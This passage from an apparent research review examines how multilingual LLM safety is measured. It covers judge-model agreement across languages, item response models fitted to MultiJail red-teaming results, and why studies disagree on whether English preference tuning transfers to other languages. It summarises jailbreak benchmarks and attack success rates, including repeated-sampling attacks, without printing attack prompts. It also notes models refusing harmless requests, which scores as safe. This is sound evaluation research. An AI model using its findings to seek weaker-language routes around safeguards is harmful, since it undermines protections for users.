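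The annotators also found many answers that they could not usefully label acceptable or unacceptable. Some Telugu answers were too garbled to contain anything harmful. One French answer passed a test only because the model had decoded a question about the first moon landing as one about the world's largest country. The institutes added a "not applicable" label for edge cases during the exercise and recommend more labels for future exercises.

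Models often didn't answer in the language of the prompt. One model answered over three-quarters of Telugu prompts in English, and 62 percent of answers in one part of the Japanese test were also in English. Telugu scores may therefore be based mostly on English text, and the judge's misses in the Japanese test may not come from poor Japanese.

The human labels also have weaknesses. Several languages had only one annotator. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they reread an answer. On a question about disabling copyright enforcement, a French and an English annotator reached opposite verdicts on similar answers, because only the French one thought the answer gave enough detail to act on. The Japanese team notes that annotators could see the judge's verdict before giving their own. This probably made them agree with the judge more often, so the true disagreement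 may be larger.

### Consistency, kappa and alpha

A judge should give the same verdict on the same answer in any language. Fu and Liu (2025) tested this in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* with parallel data in 25 languages. Five judges, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, graded answers from question answering, mathematics, translation, summarisation and dialogue tasks. Every answer was a correct reference answer, so a perfect judge would have accepted them all.

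Fu and Liu measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters. They treated each language as a rater. The general form is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where p_o is the observed share of matching verdicts and p_e is the share that chance would produce given how common each verdict is. They describe the average as about 0.3. Their published values are lower still, averaging 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5.

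Low kappas like these are hard to interpret when nearly all the verdicts should be the same. When GPT-3.5 graded a reading test, it accepted 97.7 percent of the answers and had a kappa of 0.14. At that acceptance rate, its verdicts in two languages would match 95.4 percent of the time by chance, so a kappa of 0.14 means that they matched about 96 percent of the time. Llama 3.3 had almost the same kappa, 0.15, when it graded translations, but it accepted only 53.6 percent of them. Its verdicts matched just 58 percent of the time, not much more than the 50 percent expected by chance.

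Safety grading has the same problem because most answers from a well-tuned model are safe. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues therefore report both raw agreement and Krippendorff's alpha in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026). Alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so, like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

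GPT-4o mini answered 56 prompts about violence, self-harm and other obvious harms, and 300 requests for advice or decisions in areas such as finance and hiring. The prompts and answers were translated into five languages, and six judge models answered six yes-or-no questions about each prompt-answer pair. The table shows agreement between the judges (alpha) for two of those questions.

| Language | Is it a refusal? (obvious harms) | Is it safe? (obvious harms) | Is it safe? (advice) |
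|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.04 |
| Arabic | 0.89 | 0.60 | −0.01 |
| Hindi | 0.93 | 0.48 | −0.03 |
| Telugu | 0.92 | 0.42 | −0.04 |

The judges recognised refusals equally well in every language, perhaps because refusals tend to use stock phrases. They agreed less in Hindi and Telugu on whether answers about obvious harms were safe. Part of the drop in Telugu comes from more lopsided labels, since raw agreement was 90 percent, close to the 92 percent in English.

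When grading advice, the judges agreed no more than chance would predict, even in English, so poor command of a language can't explain the disagreement. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give it in regulated fields, while the other judges mostly accepted it. A clearer definition of "safe" might settle this disagreement, but better translation wouldn't.

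### Why some studies find good agreement

Other studies report much higher agreement. For *IndicSafeEval* (2026), native speakers and a judge model graded answers to persuasive attacks in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi. When they chose only between safe and unsafe, kappa was 0.84, 0.84 and 0.81, respectively. Agreement was lower with finer grades. In IndicSafe, which has four labels and more languages, kappa between GPT-4o and the annotators was only 0.64. The annotators in both studies used the same guidelines as the judge, so a mismatch in guidelines doesn't explain the difference. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri attribute much of the disagreement to borderline cases, but giving partial credit for near misses raised kappa only to 0.67.

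*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) reported the highest agreement, which was between two model judges. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-flash graded answers from a Gemini and a DeepSeek model in a test involving Spanish and Chinese. Kappa was about 0.95 for refusals and 0.88 for unsafe answers. But Claude labelled 184 of Gemini's answers unsafe, while Qwen labelled 228, nearly a quarter more. Because Qwen was stricter throughout, the two judges produced different rates of unsafe answers but similar estimates of the effects of translating parts of a prompt, differing by at most 1.1 percentage points.

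These studies used well-resourced or fairly large languages and simple labels, and most graded answers to plainly harmful requests. Agreement between two judges also doesn't rule out errors that both make. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found only a negligible link between disagreement among judges and unusually large gaps on individual prompts, which is some evidence that the disagreement doesn't cause those gaps.

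Many researchers never check their judge models in the languages they test. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers from computational linguistics venues that used judge models in multilingual or low-resource settings. Researchers in 23 of the papers compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. One team built a dialogue judge for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese and checked it against human ratings in English alone. In two papers, researchers checked only whether the judge agreed with itself. The other eight had no check, including three that used judges in low-resource languages.

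The problem is worse for safety research. In the review's list of papers by task, only four of the 33 papers are about safety or toxicity, and three of those four are among the eight with no check.

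## Separating the effects of model, language and prompt

Two unsafe-response rates aren't comparable if they count different things, even with a perfect judge. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing such rates: conceptual coherence, meaning that the quantities behind the rates are worth comparing, and measurement validity, meaning that each rate measures its quantity accurately.

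Studies often break the first condition by allowing different numbers of attempts. One published comparison of two attacks on a Llama 2 model reported success rates of 89 and 31 percent, but the more successful attack generated 392 answers to each request and kept the most promising one, while the other generated only one. If a request has a 1 percent chance of drawing an unsafe answer on each attempt, 392 attempts will produce at least one 98 percent of the time. Even without an attack, Chouldechova and colleagues got at least one unsafe answer to 83 percent of requests when they sent each request 50 times to another Llama 2 model, at a setting that makes answers very random.

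Repeated attempts can create a gap between languages even if the number of attempts is the same in each. Suppose a model always answers the same 10 of 100 English requests unsafely and the other 90 safely, while in language X every request has a 10 percent chance of an unsafe answer. With one attempt per request, the unsafe-response rate is 10 percent in both languages. With ten attempts, still only 10 percent of requests get at least one unsafe answer in English, but about 65 percent do in X. Models answer less predictably in low-resource languages, so studies that allow many attempts will tend to find larger gaps than studies that allow only one.

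The second condition fails if the "harmful" prompts aren't harmful. One set of 160 such prompts includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the set's ten prompts about political activities and found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of them. Answering the other nine isn't necessarily unsafe, so a model that refuses them in one language isn't necessarily safer in that language. The condition also fails if the judge's errors differ between languages.

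Sending parallel prompts the same number of times in every language avoids some of these problems, but the unsafe-response rates still combine the model's general caution, the effect of the language and the peculiarities of individual prompts.

### A model borrowed from exams

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* applies item response models, a method used for exams, to safety. When pupils sit different exams, a low mark can mean a weak pupil or a hard exam. Item response models separate the two by estimating an ability for each pupil and a difficulty for each question. The paper treats language models as the pupils, harmful prompts as the questions and safe answers as the correct ones.

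In the usual notation, the probability that model j answers prompt i safely in language L is

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\Big(\alpha_i\big[\theta_j + \delta_{jL} - \beta_i - \gamma_L - \tau_{iL}\big]\Big)$$

where σ is the logistic function.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Ability | How safely the model answers in general |
| δ | Model-language adjustment | How much safer this model is in this language than its general ability suggests |
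| β | Base difficulty | How hard the prompt is to answer safely in English |
| γ | Language difficulty | How much harder all prompts are in this language |
| τ | Prompt-specific gap | How much harder this prompt is in this language, beyond the language difficulty |
| α | Discrimination | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are all zero there.

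If a model has an ability of 2 and a prompt has a base difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, the chance of a safe answer in English is σ(2), or 0.88. In a language with a difficulty of 0.5 and no adjustment for this model, the chance falls to σ(1.5), or 0.82. If the prompt also has a gap of 1 in that language, perhaps because the translation hides the harm, it falls to σ(0.5), or 0.62. Most of the drop therefore comes from the prompt's gap, so replacing the prompt would help more than retraining the model.

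The same language difficulty can have a larger effect on a weaker model. If the ability were 0.5, a language difficulty of 0.5 would lower the chance of a safe answer from 0.62 to 0.50, a drop of 12 points instead of 6. The two drops are equal only in log-odds, the scale that item response models use.

To estimate the language difficulty, meaning how much harder a language makes prompts in general, researchers need anchor items, which are prompts that the language affects only by that general amount. The statistical model sets the prompt-specific gaps for these items to approximately zero. Without anchors, if every prompt were harder by 1 in Thai, the cause could be a language difficulty of 1 or a gap of 1 on each prompt.

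### Models that are least safe in English

The researchers sent MultiJail's 315 prompts to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They ran most of the models at four randomness settings, for 61 configurations in total. Each configuration received every prompt ten times in each of ten languages, producing about 1.9 million answers, which GPT-5.2 graded. The models, which include Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and several versions of Grok 4, are more recent than those in the original MultiJail study, though newer models have since replaced them.

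English was the least safe of the ten languages for 22 of the 61 configurations, whereas in the original study it was by far the safest. The unsafe-response rates also show this reversal, so it doesn't depend on the item response model. Counting all 61 configurations exaggerates the evidence, because different settings of the same model behave almost identically. Abilities typically differed by 0.04 between settings of the same model and by 0.47 between different models. With one configuration per model, English was the least safe language for 6 of 16 models.

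Grok's average unsafe-response rate was higher in English (22.0 percent) than in Bengali (12.3 percent). The rate was lower in both languages when Grok reasoned before answering: 10.0 percent versus 35.4 percent without reasoning in English, and 6.8 percent versus 18.8 percent in Bengali.

Grok might have looked safer in Bengali or Javanese because it didn't understand the prompts. To check, the researchers had another model look for signs of incomprehension, such as a request to translate the prompt or an answer on an unrelated subject. It found them in 4.0 percent of the Javanese answers, 1.8 percent of the Swahili ones and less than 1 percent of the Bengali and English ones. Excluding these answers raised the unsafe-response rate in Javanese from 15.4 to 16.1 percent, still well below English. Incomprehension would have to affect about 15,000 of the 50,400 Javanese answers to explain the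 whole difference, over seven times as many as the check found. The check may have missed some cases, since it counts any engagement with the content as understanding, but it probably didn't miss that many.

Incomprehension is a much better explanation in another study. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 400 harmful prompts in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Native speakers graded a sample of about 120 answers for each model and language, and recorded whether the model had understood the prompt. The table gives the English and Yoruba results in percent.

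| Model | Unsafe, English | Unsafe, Yoruba | Understood, Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 | 60 | 25 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34 | 11 | 8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13 | 1 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 6 | 92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16 | 31 | 31 |
| GPT-4o mini | 18 | 41 | 72 |

Four of the six models appear less safe in English, but three of them understood few of the Yoruba prompts. The fourth, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did understand them, so its lower rate of unsafe answers in Yoruba may be real, although there were so few answers that the difference could just about be due to chance. The comprehension scores are also imperfect. Annotators judged that GPT-4o mini understood only half of the English prompts, which is implausible unless they sometimes recorded a refusal as a failure to understand.

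The reversal could also occur because people wrote MultiJail's prompts in English, making them more effective in that language. The researchers argue against this partly because they found the same reversal on XSafety. They describe XSafety as English in origin too, but most of its English prompts are translations from Chinese, so the replication is stronger evidence against this explanation than they suggest.

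The reversal also depends on the model. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) reports that two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, were substantially less safe outside English on the same MultiJail prompts. If the prompts alone caused the reversal, it should have appeared in these models too. Developers may have balanced helpfulness and caution differently, or given some models extra safety training in other languages. Nobody has traced the cause inside the models.

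### Mistranslated prompts and harmless ones

Poor translation explains little of the variation in prompt-specific gaps. On four automatic measures of quality, MultiJail's better translations had slightly smaller gaps, but the correlation was about −0.10, which means that translation quality explains about 1 percent of the variance. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali also rated all 945 translations into their languages, and their ratings had almost no correlation with the gaps (−0.01).

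A low correlation can still hide a few serious errors. The native speakers rated 40 translations as poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66, so 11 percent had some defect. Six of the 50 translations with the most extreme gaps were severe mistranslations, where about two would be expected by chance. In Bengali, a request to hot-wire a car became a question about heating one, and a request about selling drugs to children became one about selling them medicine. In Chinese, a question about drugging someone's drink became one about secretly drinking it. A model that answers the Chinese question hasn't failed to recognise a drugging, because the translated prompt doesn't mention one.

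The hot-wiring prompt alone accounts for seven of the 15 largest gaps, in languages from Swahili to Italian. It also strongly affects one of the study's conclusions, that large gaps are concentrated in physical harms such as theft and weapons. Among the 100 largest gaps, the 18 involving theft have an average of 4.0, the highest of any category. Removing the seven for hot-wiring lowers the average for the other 11 to about 2.1, slightly below the average for discrimination. Theft therefore ranks first because of a single prompt. (Mistranslation may not be the whole reason for that prompt's gaps. The Thai version had a gap of 7.9, nearly as large as the Bengali one, but isn't among the six severe errors.)

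Cultural differences may explain some of the gaps that remain. Native speakers looked at 30 prompts with perfect translations and extreme gaps, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. One was a request in Bengali for an American senator's Social Security number, which may not seem sensitive to someone from a country without such numbers. But the annotators didn't examine prompts with small gaps, so mismatches could be just as common among those.

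MultiJail also contains prompts that may be harmless in every language. One asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details online. GPT-5.2 rated the English wording of 45 of the 315 prompts (14 percent) as benign or plausibly benign. These ratings had no significant correlation with the gaps between languages, so the harmless prompts probably don't explain them. But they make the unsafe-response rates hard to interpret, because refusing to help someone protect a credit card counts as a safe response.

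### What the data cannot decide

An item response model gives each possible cause its own number, but the answers alone don't determine all of these numbers. Suppose that every model is less safe in Thai by the same amount. The formula can represent this as a high language difficulty for Thai or as a lower adjustment for each model in Thai. For any constant c, the replacement

$$\gamma_L \rightarrow \gamma_L + c, \qquad \delta_{jL} \rightarrow \delta_{jL} + c \ \text{ for every model } j$$

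leaves every predicted probability unchanged, because c cancels out. Collecting more answers doesn't help. Anchors don't help either, because they restrict only the prompt-specific gaps. What decides the split is the priors, which are assumptions about the likely size of each parameter that the researchers make before fitting the model.

Excluding the anchors, the reported share of prompts that were harder than in English was between 17 and 27 percent in seven of the non-English languages, 34 percent in Swahili and 44 percent in Javanese. These percentages include the language difficulty and the prompt-specific gaps but not the model-language adjustments, which averaged −0.26 outside English. Moving those 0.26 units from the adjustments to the language difficulty would raise the percentages without changing any predictions.

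Anchor prompts, which are assumed to be equally hard in every language, can separate a language's overall difficulty from gaps specific to particular prompts, but only if that assumption is correct. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026), a review of methods for finding test items that work differently in different groups, illustrates the danger with five items. Three are equally hard for two groups of people with the same ability, while the fourth and fifth are easier for the second group by 0.6 and 0.8. An analyst who wrongly chooses the fifth item as the anchor will conclude that the second group is more able by 0.8, that the first three items are harder for it by 0.8, and that the fourth is harder by 0.2. This incorrect account predicts exactly the same answers as the correct one.

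Without known anchors, we can choose the explanation with the smallest total shift across items. In this example, that explanation correctly leaves the first three items unchanged. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) prove in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* that this method works for items with equal discrimination if more than half of them are unaffected. Using it in a multilingual safety test means assuming that most prompts work the same way after translation.

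The MultiJail study first tried standard methods of finding anchors. One version found no prompt stable enough in all ten languages. Another found anchors so similar in difficulty that the model could barely separate language difficulty from prompt-specific gaps. The study therefore used its own procedure, which picks the 40 prompts that appear to vary least between languages.

The procedure was tested on simulated data in which it was known which prompts had a gap. The table gives the percentage of the 40 chosen anchors that had a gap and were therefore unsuitable.

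| Prompts with a gap | Gaps equally in both directions | Gaps resembling the estimated ones | All gaps in one direction | Anchors picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 25% | 0.9 | 8.8 | 8.1 | 25 |
| 40% | 2.4 | 17.3 | 33.8 | 40 |
| 50% | 4.2 | 27.0 | 60.4 | 50 |

The procedure works well if about as many prompts become harder as become easier. If half of the prompts shift in the same direction, as could happen if a translator consistently softened the wording, it mistakes the shifted prompts for the stable ones and does worse than picking anchors at random. The column based on the estimated gaps is more reassuring, but those estimates came from a model that already used the chosen anchors, so the researchers acknowledge that it is a consistency check, not independent evidence.

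They also refitted the statistical model with each of the other nine languages as the reference. The ranking of models by ability stayed similar, with an average correlation of 0.88, and English remained the least safe language for 19 to 22 configurations. The list of the 100 largest prompt-specific gaps changed much more. Two such lists typically shared about 55 entries, which is far more than expected by chance, but a developer choosing which prompts to repair would still get a noticeably different list depending on the reference language. Some of this change is unavoidable because the reference language has no gaps by definition.

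Accurate predictions can't show that the item response model separates these effects correctly, because any two versions that differ only in how they divide a shared shift make the same predictions. When the researchers hid a random fifth of the answers, the full model gave a safe answer a higher predicted probability of being safe than an unsafe one 94 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for a simple table of average results by prompt and language. For a language left out of the fitting data, the full model scored 87.5 percent, while averages based on results in that language were useless. For models from a developer left out of the data, the simple table did slightly better, at 86 percent against 83. Together, these results show that the item response model captures real regularities.

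### Does difficulty survive translation?

The MultiJail model gives each prompt a single discrimination for all ten languages, and it assumes that a reasonable number of prompts keep their relative difficulty across languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested such assumptions on questions with known answers. The study ran about 100 open-weight models on two translated benchmarks, then fitted item response models to each language separately and compared the results. One benchmark was MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and the other was a 400-question version of Global MMLU, which tests general knowledge in seven languages.

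On MGSM, the difficulty rankings agreed moderately well across languages, scoring 0.54 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The discrimination rankings scored only about 0.19, so a problem that separates strong models from weak ones in German may not do so in Telugu. When Dhar and colleagues split the models into two halves, the discriminations within a language agreed fairly well between the halves, so the low score wasn't just noise from having too few models.

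The question-level analysis used the most stable quarter of questions as anchors and tested whether the rest became easier or harder relative to English. On average, 48 percent of the tested MGSM problems and 32 percent of the tested MMLU questions shifted significantly. The MMLU rate ranged from 21 percent in Spanish to 69 percent in Swahili. Since the anchors made up a quarter of the questions, about half of all Swahili MMLU questions shifted, which is close to the limit for methods that assume most questions are unaffected.

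These were small models answering questions about mathematics and facts. Harmful prompts could easily be less stable across languages, because a threat or an insult depends much more on wording than a sum does. There is some sign of this in MultiJail, where even the prompts chosen as anchors showed differences in discrimination in an average of 3 of the 9 other languages, compared with 5.6 for the remaining prompts.

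If discrimination varies between languages, languages can differ in how strongly ability affects safety as well as in how difficult the items are. A difference of 1 in ability might then have a large effect on safety in English and a small one in Swahili, and a single ability score would not show this.

### Fitting the model before and after tuning

All 61 configurations in the MultiJail study are finished models, so the results can't show what preference tuning contributed.

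Researchers could use the same method to measure transfer by treating a model before and after English preference tuning as two test-takers. Both would answer the same prompts in every language, and the prompts' parameters would stay fixed. The change in θ would then measure the improvement in English. The improvement in language L would be the change in θ plus the change in δ, so the difference between the two improvements is

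$$T_L = \delta_L^{\text{after}} - \delta_L^{\text{before}}$$

This is the same T as in the earlier comparison of changes, now measured in log-odds for a prompt with a discrimination of 1. If T is zero, transfer is even on that scale.

In an invented example, tuning raises a model's ability from 0.5 to 2.0 and lowers its adjustment in language X from −0.3 to −0.8. X has a language difficulty of 0.5, and the prompt has a base difficulty of 0 and no gap of its own.

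| | Before tuning | After tuning | Change in percentage points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers in English | 62% | 88% | 26 | 1.5 |
| Safe answers in X | 43% | 67% | 24 | 1.0 |

The gains are almost equal in percentage points, but in log-odds the gain in X is two-thirds of the gain in English, and T is −0.5.

Comparing the two versions also removes the ambiguity between language difficulty and the model-language adjustments. If the fitting procedure wrongly moves 0.3 units from one to the other, both values of δ change by 0.3 and T stays the same. Researchers can therefore find out whether tuning helped less in a language without knowing how difficult that language is.

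Comparing a model before and after tuning requires the prompts to behave the same way for both versions. English preference data full of weapons requests might make the model refuse weapons prompts in English but not in Swahili, while leaving responses to fraud prompts unchanged in both. A statistical model that gives each prompt a fixed gap between languages would spread this effect over all the Swahili prompts. Letting the gaps differ before and after tuning would show where transfer failed, but would again require stable anchors. Answers that don't engage with the request also need to be excluded or given their own category.

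A similar comparison exists for English. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, estimated the properties of 5,067 test items from the answers of up to 192 models. To check whether a provider has secretly replaced a model, they give the current model a 40-item test and compare its estimated ability with an earlier estimate. The same test could compare a model before and after tuning, but researchers would first have to estimate the items' properties in each additional language.

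"Ability" here may not be a single quantity. The MultiJail study found that one dimension was enough to describe how models handled its different types of harm. But across eight safety benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one dimension explained only 47 percent of the differences between models, while three, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77 percent. Models that did well on two standard sets of harmful requests tended to do badly on a set of harmless requests that look harmful, with correlations of about −0.7.

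MultiJail contains mostly harmful prompts, so a language model's ability score on it probably measures mainly how readily the model refuses. Fitting a second item response model to harmless prompts, counting helpful answers as correct, would show whether English tuning had made the language model better at recognising harm in Swahili or only more likely to refuse.

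## Why studies disagree about whether transfer is even

In 2024, one research group found that preference tuning on English data alone made models much less toxic in 17 languages. Another found that tuning barely reduced harmful answers in low-resource languages, even though the training data included those languages. Newer studies have produced both kinds of result, sometimes with the same tuned model. The disagreement comes partly from differences between the models, but at least as much from which questions and languages the researchers tested and how they scored the answers.

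### Toxic continuations and harmful requests

Li and colleagues, whose English-only DPO experiment gave the optimistic result, tested their models on RTP-LX, a benchmark of about 1,000 toxic prompts. Some are professional translations from English, and others target culture-specific toxicity. Each model wrote 25 continuations of 20 tokens for every prompt, and a toxicity classifier, Perspective API, scored them. For mGPT, the chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 46.8 to 3.9 percent. Larger models improved less. Llama 3 8B, for instance, went from 64.2 to 20.1 percent, probably because the researchers trained under 2 percent of its parameters.

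The proposed mechanism also predicts that English DPO will help least in languages that mGPT represents least like English. The training worked by reducing the activity of multilingual toxic neurons, of which Li and colleagues found 36 among mGPT's nearly 200,000. A Hindi prompt should benefit only if mGPT represents it similarly to its English version, because otherwise the model's response won't depend on the same neurons.

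They measured this similarity by taking 200 parallel toxic prompts and checking how often the English prompt with the closest internal representation was the right translation. Toxicity tended to fall by a larger percentage in languages where the match was right more often, with a correlation of 0.73. With only 17 languages, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9, but the correlations for three other models were similar (0.59 to 0.78).

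The gains in Hindi, Korean and Czech may be small because mGPT was trained on little text in those languages. Similarity to English could also explain the pattern, since Romance and Germanic languages did best. Czech slightly favors the first explanation, because it gained little even though it uses the Latin alphabet and belongs to the same broad language family as English.

Shen and colleagues, who got the pessimistic result, tuned Llama 2 7B on safety and ethics examples from HH-RLHF, a human preference dataset, in five high-resource and five low-resource languages. They tested it on translated requests from AdvBench, an English collection of harmful instructions. High-resource languages gained more on every scale. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the harmful share of on-topic answers by 20.0 points in high-resource languages and 9.8 in low-resource ones, while RLHF lowered it by 11.4 and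 2.4 points. The paper's table overstates the high-resource drops by 3 points.

The group also fine-tuned the model on one language at a time, which is closer to what Li and colleagues did. Training on a high-resource language helped only in high-resource languages, and training on a low-resource language helped in neither high- nor low-resource languages.

| | Li and colleagues | Shen and colleagues |
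|---|---|---|
| Task | Continue a toxic text | Respond to a harmful request |
| Training data | English pairs about toxicity | English preference data about safety and ethics, with translations into the other test languages |
| Models | mGPT, BLOOM, Aya-23, Llama 2 and Llama 3 | Llama 2 |
| Languages | 17, all high- or mid-resource | 5 high-resource and 5 low-resource |
| Scorer | Perspective API | GPT-4, reading answers translated into English |
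| Scale | Chance of a toxic text in 25 attempts | Harmful share of on-topic answers |

The choice of model can't fully explain the disagreement, because both groups tuned Llama 2 7B. In the toxicity experiment, the model's chance of producing a toxic continuation fell from 55.5 to 21.4 percent after tuning.

The choice of languages explains more of the disagreement. Li and colleagues could test only languages that Perspective API supports, which ruled out Hausa, Igbo and the other languages where Shen and colleagues found the smallest gains. Both groups found that tuning helped in languages such as Spanish and Chinese. If Li and colleagues had had an Igbo version of RTP-LX and a classifier able to score it, they might well have reached a mixed conclusion instead of an optimistic one. The retrieval results suggest this too, since they predict weak transfer wherever a model represents a language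 differently from English.

The tasks also differ in how easy they are to pass. A continuation passes if it isn't toxic, so a model can succeed by changing the subject. In one example, the tuned mGPT continued a violent threat with a bland sentence that reads like a press report. Tuning on English text could teach a model to steer away from abuse in many languages without teaching it to recognise a request for help with a crime.

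Shen and colleagues, by contrast, excluded irrelevant answers, which were the majority. After supervised fine-tuning, only 37.8 percent of answers in high-resource languages and 28.2 percent in low-resource ones were on topic. As a share of all prompts, harmful answers fell from about 26 to 22 percent in high-resource languages but stayed at about 20 percent in low-resource ones. The 9.8-point improvement in low-resource languages disappears because the model also gave on-topic answers more often. Counting harmful answers as a share of all prompts would therefore have strengthened the pessimistic conclusion.

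### One tuned model on several tests

Testing one tuned model on several benchmarks removes many of these differences. Krasnodębska and colleagues did this with two Llama 3.1 models that lacked working refusals. They trained both with DPO on 2,889 pairs, all in English, each with a refusal as the preferred answer and a harmful answer as the rejected one.

Their own test, RefusEU, has 1,400 harmful requests in each of 12 European languages. Language models wrote the requests separately in each language, so the sets aren't parallel. The researchers also used two toxicity benchmarks, RTP-LX and PolygloToxicityPrompts. Two guard models graded the answers, and GPT-4o mini decided when they disagreed. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses before and after English tuning.

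| Model and test | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, RefusEU | 59.8 → 1.8 | 59.0 → 3.3 |
| Llama 8B, RTP-LX | 20.6 → 1.6 | 15.7 → 0.4 |
| Llama 8B, PolygloToxicityPrompts | 19.4 → 3.3 | 19.3 → 2.1 |
| Llama 70B, RefusEU | 67.2 → 1.2 | 68.7 → 9.1 |

On RefusEU, the tuned 8B model is less safe in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, but on RTP-LX it is safer in the low-resource ones. Chance is unlikely to explain this disagreement, because with about 1,000 prompts per language, the final RTP-LX rates correspond to about 94 unsafe answers in the six high-resource languages and about 25 in the six low-resource ones.

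On RTP-LX, too, the comparison depends on whether the reduction is absolute or relative. Tuning lowered the rate of unsafe answers by 19.0 percentage points in high-resource languages and 15.3 in low-resource ones, but the relative reduction was larger in low-resource languages (97 percent against 92).

"Low-resource" here means Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, which all have far more text available than Igbo or Kamba, two languages in Shen and colleagues' low-resource group. Low-resource averages from two papers may therefore cover languages with very different amounts of text.

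Krasnodębska and colleagues' conclusion that English tuning isn't enough rests mainly on the 70B model, which still answered 19.8 percent of Slovenian requests unsafely. But the 8B model's average RefusEU rate over all 12 languages was 2.5 percent after English-only tuning, lower than the 3.5 percent after tuning on all 12 languages with twelve times as many pairs.

The researchers also tuned the 8B model on each language separately. In seven of the 11 other languages, English training worked better than training in the language itself. In Latvian, for example, the unsafe-response rate was 6.2 percent after English training and 8.1 percent after Latvian training. Latvian training transferred poorly to English, where the model still answered 35 percent of requests unsafely. An experiment could therefore suggest that safety transfers rather well or hardly at all, depending on whether it trained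 the model on English or Latvian.

But the 8B model got its good scores while often answering in the wrong language. After English-only tuning, it answered just 23 percent of Slovak prompts in Slovak, down from 74 percent, and 44 percent of Slovenian prompts in Slovenian, down from 87. The graders still counted these answers as safe. If the test had required a safe answer in the user's language, the model could have passed on at most 23 percent of Slovak prompts, and English-only tuning would have looked like a failure.

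The 70B model nearly always answered in the language of the prompt. If the smaller model sometimes switched to English, the language in which it had learned to refuse, that may partly explain why it looked safer, but nobody has tested this.

### MultiJail and AdvBench-x

Two tests of harmful requests can disagree as sharply as a toxicity test and a refusal test. In *MPO*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) tuned models on 100 English preference pairs about safety and their machine translations into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili. They then tested the models on MultiJail and on AdvBench-x, a translated version of AdvBench, and used GPT-4o to grade the answers. The table gives the percentage of Llama 3.1 8B's responses that were unsafe before and after DPO, for the languages that both tests include.

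| Language | MultiJail | AdvBench-x |
|---|---|---|
| English | 14.6 → 6.4 | 1.5 → 0.8 |
| Chinese | 20.3 → 3.2 | 12.5 → 1.2 |
| Arabic | 16.8 → 2.5 | 6.2 → 0.4 |
| Korean | 52.4 → 15.9 | 19.2 → 5.6 |
| Bengali | 49.5 → 22.9 | 40.1 → 8.8 |
| Swahili | 37.8 → 37.1 | 48.6 → 18.2 |

DPO barely improved the model's Swahili results on MultiJail, but the same tuned model improved by 30 points in Swahili on AdvBench-x, more than in any other language except Bengali. The Swahili gain was 7.6 points smaller than the English gain on MultiJail and 29.6 points larger on AdvBench-x.

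The reversal also appears in log-odds, where Swahili improves by 0.9 less than English on MultiJail and 0.7 more on AdvBench-x. The 0.7 figure is uncertain because the English rates on AdvBench-x come from only about eight unsafe answers before tuning and four afterwards, but the 30-point gain in Swahili is far too large to be due to chance.

The paper doesn't explain the contrast, but the prompts may be one cause. MultiJail's prompts come mostly from real conversations, while AdvBench consists of plain instructions, and a small set of training pairs may have prepared the model better for one kind of prompt than the other.

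The grading could also contribute. Zhao and colleagues counted an attack as failed only if the model gave a meaningful refusal, so an irrelevant answer counted as unsafe. If many of Llama's Swahili answers to MultiJail were irrelevant, learning to refuse wouldn't necessarily have made its other answers coherent. Shen and colleagues would have excluded irrelevant answers, and a toxicity classifier would have labeled most of them non-toxic. Counting them separately would show how much of the 37 percent was harmful.

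MPO, the method that gives the paper its name, tries to even out the gains. It starts from the model's preference for a safe answer y₊ over an unsafe one y₋ in language L:

$$g_L = \frac{1}{|y_+|}\log \pi(y_+ \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_-|}\log \pi(y_- \mid x)$$

Here π is the probability that the model assigns to an answer, and |y| is the answer's length in tokens. Dividing by length prevents long answers from looking improbable merely because they are long. In the untuned Llama, this preference averaged 1.58 in English but only 0.05 in Swahili, so the model assigned about equal probability to safe and unsafe Swahili answers.

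DPO pushes the preference up separately for each translated pair. MPO instead trains the model to bring the preference in each other language close to the original model's preference for the matching English pair, by minimising

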